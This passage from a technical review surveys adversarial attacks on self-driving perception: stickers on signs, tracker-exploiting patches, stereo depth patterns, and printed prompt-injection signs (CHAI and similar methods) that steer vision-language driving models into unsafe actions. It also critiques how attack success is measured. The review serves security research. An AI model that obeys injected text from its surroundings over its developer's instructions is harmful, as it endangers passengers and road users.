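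The low speed probably made the attacks harder, because it gave the cars more time to recognise the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The two successes on C2 are more impressive for this reason, since the stickers hid the sign throughout a very slow approach. Some of the 28 failed attacks might have succeeded at normal speed.

### Signs that a car remembers

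While looking for the cause of the failures, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory long after it has disappeared. They parked each car, held up a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still responded to the sign after a minute, even when it had been shown for only one second, but C1 did not. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the system drops the sign when the car passes its position, not after a fixed time. The trackers described earlier usually drop an object within about three seconds.

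To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker must prevent every detection that is long enough for the car to store the sign. To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs only one such detection. Suppose a detector can find a clean sign from distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$, and the system needs time $t$ to memorise a sign. The car then has about $d/vt$ opportunities to memorise it. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ equal stretches and estimate the chance of success over the whole approach as

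$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-g_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}.$$

SysHA applies to hiding attacks and SysAA to attacks that make a sign appear. In stretch $i$, hiding attacks succeed in a fraction $f_i$ of frames and appearing attacks in a fraction $g_i$.

With $d = 30$ m, $v = 12$ m/s and $t = 0.5$ seconds, the car has five chances to detect the sign. A hiding attack, which must work every time, succeeds in $0.9^5$, or 59%, of approaches if it works in 90% of frames throughout the approach. An attack that makes a sign appear in only 10% of frames succeeds in 41%, because it needs to work only once. If both work in half of the frames, the hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and the appearing attack in 97%.

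Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to printed attacks they filmed outdoors from up to 30 m away. For the table, they tested each hiding attack on the detector its inventors designed it for, with white-box access. The last column is an average over three speeds and many values of $t$.

| Hiding attack | Average over all distances | Weakest 5 m stretch | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% (at 5–10 m) | 6.6% |
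| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% (at 5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% (at 15–20 m) | 5.2% |

When they tested the same three attacks on six other detectors, the attacks succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames, but their average SysHA was only 12.6%. Memory helps attacks that create false signs just as much as it hinders attacks that hide real ones. Zhao and colleagues had also designed an attack that makes a sign appear. With white-box access, it worked in only about a third as many frames as their hiding attack, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. Refining such an attack further brings little benefit. One published improvement raised the success rate of another false sign from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but the estimate for the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

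These estimates depend heavily on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The shortest display that Wang and colleagues tried was one second, and they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 0.05 seconds, the car in the example above would have 50 opportunities instead of five, and the hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would succeed in 0.5% of approaches. SysHA may also be too low because it treats misses as independent, as the earlier tracker calculation did.

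SysHA also measures whether the car eventually detects the sign, not whether it does so in time to stop. Zhao and colleagues' attack hid the sign in at least 99% of frames beyond 15 m, but in only 57 to 85% at closer range. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop even with hard braking. Its dashboard might first display the sign at 8 m, too late to stop at the line, but SysHA would still count the attack as a failure. SysHA is a reasonable measure for a car that only informs the driver, but the 2023 study of stop signs in simulation used a better approach for one that brakes by itself, because it excluded views from closer than the braking distance.

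The simplest explanation for the low success rate on production cars is that most of the patterns did not transfer to the cars' detectors at all. Wang and colleagues consider memory of signs a major reason, but their results suggest that it is not the main one. C1 had no such memory, yet it displayed the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did remember signs.

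### Moving an object instead of hiding it

An attacker can also make a car misjudge where an object is. According to Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, an attack that only hides an object must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect despite the tracker. Their own attack needs only a few successful frames, because it uses the tracker's persistence against it:

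1. The driving software detects and tracks a car ahead that has a patch on its rear.
2. Once the patch is in range, it suppresses the correct bounding box and makes the detector report a similar box slightly to one side.
3. The false box still overlaps the expected position, so the tracker takes it for the same car and concludes that the car is moving sideways.
4. When the false detections stop, the tracker continues to predict this sideways movement until it drops the track. It also needs several consistent detections of the real car before it starts a new one.

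Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and the false one is 10 pixels further to the left. Their intersection over union is 0.82, so a tracker would probably match them. If it then moves its estimate 10 pixels per frame and drops objects after six missed frames, it will place the car another 60 pixels to the left. If it waits for 40 missed frames, the added shift is 400 pixels, or four times the car's width. Real trackers smooth their estimates, so the actual error would be smaller. A longer wait best protects a tracker against hidden objects, but it also makes this attack last longer.

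Ma and colleagues tried to make a vehicle directly ahead seem to move out of the way, so that the software might drive into it. They also tried to make a vehicle at the roadside seem to move into the lane, so that the software would brake for no reason. The attacker needs the detector's parameters but not the tracker's.

The average success rate of 98.1% comes from two sets of recorded driving images and covers combinations of four detectors and four trackers, including those of open driving systems. An earlier digital-only attack of the same type was about a quarter as successful. For the physical tests, Ma and colleagues attached a patch to the rear of a real car and varied the background, the light and the direction of the false movement. The attack misled the perception software in 77.5% of cases on average, while the software worked normally in all cases without an attack.

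Ma and colleagues tested the attack's effect on driving by running the open driving system Baidu Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. An average of 81.3% of runs ended in a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop, depending on the attack's goal. Because these runs were simulated, they do not show how a real car would react to the printed patch. The attack also assumes white-box access to the detector, so it is unclear whether it would work on a production car whose detector is secret.

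### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

In a stereo camera with focal length $f$ in pixels and lenses a distance $B$ apart, an object at distance $Z$ shifts between the two images by

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

pixels. The software tries many shifts and keeps the one with the lowest matching cost $C$, the measured difference between the two image regions. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

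for any whole number $n$, so several shifts fit almost equally well. With $f = 1200$ and lenses 12 cm apart, an object 12 m away shifts by 12 pixels. If it carries a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match too, and the software may place the object at 18 m or 9 m.

In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that such patterns could trick every type of stereo system in a new study. Sara Rampazzi's group, working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, traditional matching algorithms and neural networks. In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle rather than printing it, and the perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was.

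The press release describes the error as large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. This wording leaves unclear whether the test vehicle braked or the researchers inferred that it would. The release gives no distances, error sizes or numbers of runs. Rampazzi's group will present the full study in November 2026 at CCS, a computer security conference. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

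Other work suggests that repetition alone is often not enough. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) placed a patch with a plain repeated pattern 7 m away, and the stereo network estimated 7.1 m. They conclude that simple repetition creates too little ambiguity within a small patch. An optimised patch with a more structured pattern misled two stereo networks and, in real surroundings, commercial Intel RealSense depth cameras. The Florida researchers, however, report that a small pattern can be enough if it is well placed. The findings may differ because of the pattern's size or the depth software, but the release gives too little detail to compare them.

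*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a test with cameras mounted 1.8 m high on a real ground vehicle, as on a typical SUV. The vehicle drove towards two patches, stopped 2 m away and recorded about 144 pairs of images per test. It only collected images and did not react to the depth errors. It had no laser scanner to measure the true distance, so the researchers estimated reference values from the stereo images themselves.

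### Why results differ between cars

Wang and colleagues' tests on C2 are the clearest evidence that results do not carry over from one case to another. Two altered stop signs fooled the car every time, but none of the altered speed-limit signs did, with the same camera, speed and light. If an attack does not carry over from one sign to another on the same car, there is little reason to expect it to work on another manufacturer's system.

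The researchers can only guess why C2's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable. A manufacturer that wants few false alarms may require high confidence before displaying a sign, so a sticker that lowers the confidence only slightly can keep the sign from being displayed. Development cycles are also long, so a new car may contain an older network. Maps probably did not cause the failures on the other cars, since no map includes a temporary sign on the roof of a car park.

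Vehicles also differ in what their software does after detecting a sign or lane line. A sticker has to work for the entire approach if the car keeps detected signs in memory, but not if it discards them. When a speed-limit sign is misread only part of the time, the dashboard ends up showing the last reading if later readings replace earlier ones, and the first reading if they don't. Keen Lab's result likewise depended on how one version of Autopilot steered when the real lane lines ended. Another system, or a later version of Autopilot, might detect the same false line but not follow it.

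Market share is a poor guide to how widely a result applies. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes all sales of the five brands they list, and they tested only four. Those four account for between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand they left out. Even that range holds only if one model represents every car of its brand, whatever its camera and software version.

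## Signs and patches against vehicles guided by vision-language models

The production cars in the previous section detect a limited set of things, such as lane lines and certain types of sign. Some experimental driving systems instead use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and a written prompt and answers in text. Such a model can interpret situations that nobody listed in advance, such as a hand-written sign at roadworks, but it can also follow written instructions that an attacker has put beside the road.

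### How a sign becomes an instruction

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big).$$

The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the camera image $I$ into lists of numbers, and $f_t$ does the same with the prompt $p$, which contains the developer's instructions. The language model $f_l$ processes both together and produces the answer $y$, such as "brake". Because words on a sign and in the prompt get the same kind of representation, the model may treat the sign as part of its instructions.

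Misleading a vehicle with text on a sign is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), people had until then thought of prompt injection as a purely digital problem. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it can probably never rule out prompt injection completely. A vehicle can't ignore all writing, because it has to obey real signs.

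People can read a sign of this kind, unlike an optimised pixel pattern, so a passer-by may notice and report it. An attacker could make this less likely by using a language that few people nearby understand. In single examples, Burbano and colleagues used signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English to get a model to choose an unsafe turn.

Words may also survive blur and colour changes better than computed patterns do, because they keep their meaning as long as the model can read them. Legibility still limits the range. With the camera from the earlier examples ($f = 1200$), letters 15 cm tall span 18 pixels at 10 m but only 4.5 at 40 m, where a model would probably struggle to read them.

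### The search for wording and colours

A sign with a suitable command does not always work. In one example, OpenAI's model GPT-4o kept a car stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go ahead, but told the car to go when the same word appeared in different colours. Burbano and colleagues' method, CHAI, therefore searches for wording and appearance together:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)\big) = y_i^t\Big].$$

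Here $\pi$ is the sign's wording and colours, $g$ draws the sign into image $I_i$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model $f$ gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The sum covers several images, so the sign has to work from more than one view, much as in expectation over transformation.

The search has two stages:

1. A second language model proposes short commands. The program draws each one into sample images, puts them to the target model and reports the results back, so that later proposals can improve on earlier ones. This produces a list of up to ten phrases.
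2. The program tries random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the most successful, and draws further combinations more often from similar ones.

In the driving tests, the wording mattered somewhat more than the colours. For attacks meant to make GPT-4o drive on, phrases from the list in plain colours succeeded in 66% of cases, a less carefully chosen phrase with optimised colours in 58%, and the full search in 84%. In a drone-landing task, the same three methods succeeded in 26%, 6% and 73% of cases, so optimising the colours helped a great deal when the wording was also well chosen.

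Optimising a sign for several images also made it much more likely to work on new ones. Signs computed for a single landing image succeeded in 84% of cases on that image but only 48% on new images. A sign computed for many images succeeded in 73% of cases on those images and 71% on new ones.

CHAI is a black-box attack because it needs only the model's answers. But Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the developer's prompt and can query the same model in advance. Both conditions would be much easier to meet with a public model such as GPT-4o than with a car maker's private one.

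### Results on images, in simulation and on a small robot

Most of the published success rates come from still images into which software had drawn the sign. Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks:

- In the driving task, the model chose an action such as braking or turning.
- In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs.
- In the tracking task, which used a system called CloudTrack, a drone had to recognise a particular police car, and the attacker put a misleading label on another car.

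The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal, for GPT-4o and for InternVL2.5, a smaller model whose parameters are public.

| Task and images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, images used in the search | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Driving, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
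| Landing, images used in the search | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Landing, new images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, images used in the search | 0% | 92.0% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Tracking, new images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

An earlier version of *CHAI* (2025) gave attack success rates of 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking with GPT-4o, and news reports still quote those figures. The 81.8% rate for driving is the same in both versions.

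The 81.8% is a share of answers in an open-loop test where no vehicle moved, not a result for a complete driving system. Burbano and colleagues took the questions from DriveLM, a system that asks a model about six camera views in turn, but put them to general-purpose models. The images came from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, and adding one raised that rate by only 18 to 25 percentage points in the driving task.

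Burbano and colleagues also added artificial rain to the new landing and tracking images. With GPT-4o, the landing attack still succeeded in 72% of cases, while the tracking attack's success rate fell from 91% to 80%. With InternVL2.5, both rates rose by about 10 points. Rain may have made the model less reliable overall, but the results include no rainy images without a sign to check this against. The tests did not vary blur or distance separately, so the evidence that blur and distance weaken words less than patterns is indirect.

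The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone. Without an attack, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the roof strewn with debris, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs, though the paper does not give the number of runs. The sign kept working as the lighting and the drone's height and angle changed. Burbano and colleagues did not run a closed-loop test with a simulated car, where a controller or a route check might have intervened.

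For the hardware test, the researchers placed a second robot in front of a small robotic vehicle, so the correct command was to stop. They computed signs from photographs of the scene, printed them, and attached them to the second robot or set them up beside it.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

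The researchers photographed these signs with a real camera, under different lighting and from different positions. But the percentages appear to count commands given for individual photographs, and the paper reports no speeds or collision counts. In the runs without an attack, the researchers removed the sign. A sign with neutral words would have shown how much of the effect came from the command on the attack sign.

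In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned that the robot might collide with something, but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go forward. This suggests that better object detection alone would not have prevented the error, although a model's stated reasons are not always what determined its answer.

### Patches against driving models

Pixel patterns can also mislead vision-language models. Burbano and colleagues tried a conventional patch on the landing task and found it much weaker than their signs. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%. However, they used a different model for this test and optimised the patch only to change the final answer. Other researchers have had more success with patterns designed to change how the model interprets the scene.

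Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, developed such a method, called CAD. It does not query the target model at all. Instead it uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, as a surrogate. The attack starts from a driving mistake and has GPT-4o work backwards to a false description of the scene that would explain it. It then looks for an image change $\delta$ that minimises

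$$\alpha\Big[1 - S\big(E_v(x+\delta),\, E_t(\hat y)\big)\Big] + \beta L_h + \gamma\, S\big(E_v(x+\delta),\, E_v(x)\big).$$

$E_v$ and $E_t$ are CLIP's encoders for images and text, and $S$ measures how similar their outputs are. The first term pulls the altered image towards the false description $\hat y$. The second, $L_h$, is meant to reverse CLIP's classification of whether the scene is safe. The third pushes the altered image away from the original image $x$. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance the three terms.

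Wang and colleagues tested the attack on recorded images, in the CARLA simulator and on small robots.

| Test | Measure | No attack | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images, Dolphins | Average answer score | 44.9 | 34.7 |
| Recorded images, DriveLM | Average answer score | 53.6 | 46.3 |
| CARLA, LMDrive | Driving score | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| CARLA, LMDrive | Route completion | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Small robots, Dolphins | Runs completed without a collision | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

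Dolphins, DriveLM and LMDrive are models built for driving. In the first two kinds of test, the attack changed pixels directly, by up to about 25 brightness levels out of 255. The simulated driving score fell by about a fifth, mainly because the vehicle committed more infractions. Route completion fell by less than 5 points, which is within the range of variation between repeated runs without an attack.

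The paper's headline result is a 61.11% fall in route completion on "real" vehicles. These were two small commercial robots, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a track that the researchers had built. Dolphins converted the camera image into a command such as "turn left", and a second language model turned the command into instructions for the wheels. Wang and colleagues put printed patches on a model stop sign and on another robot that served as an obstacle. The share of completed runs fell from 72.22% to 11.11%, a drop of 61.11 percentage points, or about 85% in relative terms.

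Such a large difference is very unlikely to be chance, even with only 18 runs per condition. But the computed pattern may not have caused all of it. Wang and colleagues compared the patched objects only with bare ones, and a large plain sheet of paper on a stop sign might also cause errors. The robots also failed 5 of 18 runs without any patch.

The robot test showed a much bigger effect than the CARLA simulation, but the two are hard to compare. The printed patches could change the surface by any amount, while the changes in CARLA were limited in strength. The tests also used different models and tasks, and "route completion" meant the share of runs finished without a collision in the robot test but a simulator score in CARLA.

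### Making a model report a false stop sign

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the more specific goal of making a model report a stop sign that is not there. The method first uses GPT-4o to pick a surface in the scene where someone could plausibly attach a patch. It then computes a pattern that several versions of CLIP represent much like a picture of a stop sign, while shrinking the patch to about 1% of the image. It also uses expectation over transformation.

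They tested 992 nuScenes images without stop signs on 12 general models, asking each model which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer counted as a success. With the patch, the success rate ranged from 10.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% on GPT-4o. Without a patch, it was zero on every model. Two older patch methods, designed for simpler recognition tasks, did not exceed 9% on any model.

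The 40.3% result on GPT-4o, from a patch covering only 1% of the image, suggests that Burbano and colleagues' comparison underestimates how effective a pixel patch can be. But the tasks differ, because naming a false stop sign does not require the model to ignore a visible danger.

*PhysPatch* offers limited evidence that its attack works in the physical world. The method computes a separate patch for each image, so the attacker has to know the view in advance. The patches in the main test changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels, a change so faint that printing might erase much of the patches' effect. Guo and colleagues tried the attack in 10 real scenes, but they show only one successful example and give no success rate. They did not drive a vehicle, and they left out models built for driving, such as Dolphins and DriveLM, because they considered them too narrow for a general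 evaluation.

### Mobileye's reply and use in production cars

For the February 2026 article *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* on the news site The Drive, Ismail (2026) asked industry experts whether signs like those in CHAI could affect cars on the road. The driving-system developer Mobileye replied that they would be a concern only if a vehicle relied solely on one vision-language model for both sensing and control. The company said its system combines several AI models with mathematically provable safety limits. One part proposes a route, a second checks it, and a third supplies an alternative if the check fails. Mobileye also collects data from other cars, so its software can give less weight to a new sign that other drivers have not followed.

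The experiments do not contradict this reply. Burbano and colleagues' driving tests and Wang and colleagues' robots used the arrangement that Mobileye describes as vulnerable, in which a model's answer is the final decision. None of the studies describes an independent planner that could reject that answer. In Wong and colleagues' simulations, a GPS rule overrode a misled network, which shows that even a simple check can stop some attacks.

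But the experiments do not confirm Mobileye's reply either, and the company gave The Drive no test results. Its argument is strongest for collisions, because radar or a laser scanner can detect a pedestrian whatever a sign says. Neither sensor can establish whether a sign that closes a lane or orders a detour is genuine. Data from other drivers would help with a sign that contradicts established traffic, but a genuine roadworks sign can also do this when it is new. A check for dangerous manoeuvres might also allow the unnecessary stop that a false stop sign would cause.

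Ismail quotes an unnamed source at a self-driving company as saying that, as of 26 February 2026, no production car was governed solely by a vision-language model. The article names no production or near-production system with such a model in its control path. The source's statement does not rule out cars in which such a model suggests manoeuvres to other software. The effect of a misleading sign on such a car would depend on how often that software rejects the suggestions.

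## How success is measured and how far results can be compared

Published success rates are percentages of different things, including video frames, a language model's answers, dashboard displays and complete drives. Two attacks with the same rate can therefore affect a vehicle quite differently, and an attack with a lower rate can be more dangerous than one with a higher rate.

### Seven measures of one approach to a stop sign

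Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 12 m/s, and its camera can see the sign from 48 m away. At 20 frames per second the car covers 0.6 m per frame, so the approach takes 80 frames. The detector finds the unaltered sign in all of them. The tracker drops a sign after six missed frames. The car brakes at 6 m/s² and starts as late as it can, 12 m before the line.

Pattern A hides the sign in the first 50 frames, from 48 m to 18 m. The detector then finds it, and the car stops in time. Pattern B hides the sign in frames 41 to 70, from 24 m to 6 m. The detector finds the sign early on, but the tracker has dropped it by the time the car should brake. When the detector finds it again, only 6 m remain, and the car crosses the line at about 8.5 m/s.

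| Measure | What it records | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per frame | Share of frames with the sign missed | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Success over consecutive frames | Longest unbroken run of misses | 50 frames | 30 frames |
| Steering error | Difference from the normal steering angle | 0° | 0° |
| Lateral deviation | Distance from the lane centre | 0 m | 0 m |
| Stop-line violation | Whether the car crosses the line without stopping | No | Yes |
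| Collision | Whether the car hits something | No | Depends on traffic |
| Route completion | Share of the planned route driven | 100% | 100% |

Pattern A does better on both measures of the detector, but only pattern B makes the car run the sign. Pattern B would fail too if the car remembered signs, as some production cars do.

The collision rate depends on other traffic. If another vehicle is crossing in one run out of ten, pattern B could have a violation rate of 100% and a collision rate of 10%. Route completion does not reflect the violation, because the car still reaches its destination. An attack that leaves a car standing at a false stop sign results in low route completion but perhaps no collisions.

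*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts driving measures into safety (such as collision rate), functionality (such as route completion) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). Needless hard braking on an empty road might affect only the etiquette measures.

### Lane accuracy and distance from the lane centre

Researchers usually compare lane detectors by their accuracy on images. In the widely used TuSimple benchmark, a detected point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line, and accuracy is the share of correct points. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, proposed measuring end-to-end lateral deviation instead:

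$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|.$$

Here $L_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$, $C_t$ is the position of the lane centre, and $T_E$ is the length of the test, which was one second in the experiments. The experiments simulated the drives from recorded frames, as in the earlier study of dirt-like road patches, and OpenPilot's controller chose the steering.

Accuracy may not reflect driving performance because it gives all points equal weight, while the controller depends more on those close to the car. A detected line that runs parallel to the real one but 25 pixels to the side scores zero, yet the car may still follow the lane. Accuracy also gives the far line of the neighbouring lane the same weight as the lines of the car's own lane.

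Sato and Chen tested four lane detectors on 100 one-second recordings, with and without a road patch 36 m long.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.72 m |

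SCNN was the most accurate detector under attack, but the car drifted 10 cm further with it than with PolyLaneNet. For each detector, Sato and Chen also correlated accuracy with deviation across the recordings. Under attack, the correlations were weak, between −0.27 and 0.08.

Without an attack, the correlations between accuracy and deviation were between −0.57 and −0.65. A smaller deviation is better, so a negative correlation means that the two measures agree. Sato and Chen seem to misread it as a sign that work on improving accuracy may have made driving worse. The difference in ranking was also sensitive to training. After further training on 100 other recordings, SCNN had both the highest accuracy under attack (0.67) and the smallest deviation (0.52 m). The better-supported finding is that accuracy does little to predict how far an attack will push the car.

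Average deviation doesn't show how often a car left its lane. A car centred in a typical US highway lane crosses the line when it deviates by 0.735 m. All four averages are below that, but individual runs may have gone well beyond it.

Because the full calculation is slow, Sato and Chen also propose a version for single frames. It uses the detected lane lines for one step, then steers the simulated car along the true lane centre and records the largest deviation, divided by the number of steps. Under attack, its correlation with the full measure was 0.93 to 0.97. Some of this agreement probably arises because the frames came from the attacked drive, in which the car was already off centre.

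Even results for the same measure may not be comparable. *Highway Hijackers*, by Blazevic, Toch and Basic, uses end-to-end lateral deviation in the MetaDrive simulator but takes the maximum over as much as 8 or 10 seconds, which gives a steering error far longer to build up than one second does. It also counts an attack as successful if the car leaves the road or if the software loses track of the lanes for most of the last 0.4 seconds. The simulated car brakes when it detects no lanes, so in some of the attacks counted as successful, the car could have stopped safely in its lane.

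### What a few runs can show

When an attack succeeds in nine of ten runs, the true success rate could be well below 90%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments.

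| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

Ten runs can show that an attack is possible, but they are a poor basis for ranking attacks. If two attacks were equally good, a gap as large as nine successes against six would still appear about 30% of the time. Ten failures also don't show that an attack never works. In the 2023 simulations by Wang and colleagues, there were no violations in ten runs at one speed, but the true rate at that speed could still have been as high as 28%.

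Counting frames instead of runs makes a small experiment look larger than it is, because neighbouring frames are so similar. With $N$ runs of $m$ frames each and a correlation of $\rho$ between frames from the same run, the data are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. Ten runs of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 20 independent frames, not 1,000. And no number of runs with one printed pattern on one car can show how well the attack works on other cars.

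### The controls a sound test needs

A test needs runs without an attack because detectors also miss unaltered signs. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, for example, the stickers had an average success rate of 71.2% against YOLOv2, but the detector missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, averaged the same way. The stickers therefore added less than five percentage points to the miss rate.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, build this correction into their attack success rate:

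$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{signs detected without the patch but not with it}}{\text{signs detected without the patch}}.$$

They count a sign with the wrong label as not detected. Blazevic and colleagues apply a similar rule to driving and include a scenario only if the car completes it without the attack.

A test also needs a harmless pattern of the same size for comparison, like the plain squares in D'Urso and colleagues' sticker tests. Suppose a detector misses the bare sign in 5% of runs, a sign with a plain grey square in 30%, and a sign with the adversarial patch in 75%. The patch raises the miss rate by 70 percentage points, but only 45 of those are due to its pattern, since a plain square raises the rate by 25.

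Results obtained at one speed on a sunny afternoon may not hold at another speed or at dusk. In *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Junjie Shen, Wang and colleagues simulated stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the vehicle.

Researchers should also state what the attacker knows about the model and, separately, about the rest of the vehicle. Most of the attacks in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Tehrani and colleagues, need white-box access to the model but almost no knowledge of the other software. If the two kinds of knowledge aren't reported separately, "black-box" could describe an attacker who has all the model's parameters. Tehrani and colleagues often had to infer the attacker's knowledge from the description of the algorithm.

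Finally, the test should include something the attacker did not use to compute the pattern. New photographs of the same type of sign show whether a patch works on other signs, but not whether it works on another detector. To support a claim about production cars, researchers need to test the attack on cars they did not use to design it, as in the test of 30 combinations on four recent models.

### Attacks that look strong on simpler tests

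REAP measures how much a simple test can overstate an attack. Hingun and colleagues took 14,651 traffic signs from 8,433 street photographs and worked out how a patch would look on each one. They used the sign's outline to calculate its perspective. For the lighting, they compared the brightness of the photographed sign with that of a standard picture of it, and adjusted the patch $P$ to

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta,$$

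where $\alpha$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. They checked the method against 44 photographs of real signs with printed patches. The typical colour error was about 11% of the brightness range, so the match was good but not exact.

The REAP paper compares its benchmark with a test of the kind common in earlier work, which pastes one standard drawing of each sign onto varied backgrounds and rotates it slightly. The table gives attack success rates on three detectors in a version of REAP that groups the signs into 11 classes. The attacker had white-box access and computed one patch for each class.

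| Patch size | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Simple | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| | Realistic | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Simple | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| | Realistic | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Simple | 99.6% | 100% | 96.4% |
| | Realistic | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

The simple test overstated the success of the smallest patch by 29 to 50 percentage points. It also poorly predicted which types of sign were most vulnerable, so researchers can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

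Lighting mattered more than perspective. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. But some of the gap between the two tests may exist because the attacker in the simple test computed the patch on the same drawing that appeared in the test, while in the realistic one the patch had to work on many different real signs.

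Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. Their results support this conclusion much better for small patches than for large ones. The largest patches, about as big as those in well-known earlier attacks on stop signs, still succeeded on more than four signs in five. The benchmark consists of still images with patches added by software, so it cannot show whether a vehicle would have stopped.

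### How often studies measure the vehicle's behaviour

Junjie Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for autonomous driving, mostly from 2017 to 2021. They divided the papers into 63 entries, of which only 16 (25.4%) measured effects on driving. For object detection by camera, the most studied area, the share was 7.4%. In reviews of other security research, all attack studies on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition included such measurements. One likely reason for the low share in autonomous driving is the price of a suitable vehicle, about $250,000 according to the review. The share may have risen since 2021.

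Tehrani and colleagues looked only for studies that measured the vehicle's behaviour. They started with 9,748 papers from January 2017 to January 2024, narrowed them down by venue, title and abstract, and added others through citations. They read 50 in full and kept 21 (42%). This percentage can't be used to estimate how many studies measure vehicle behaviour, because the 50 were already a selection and some were excluded for other reasons, such as attacking a sensor rather than a neural network.

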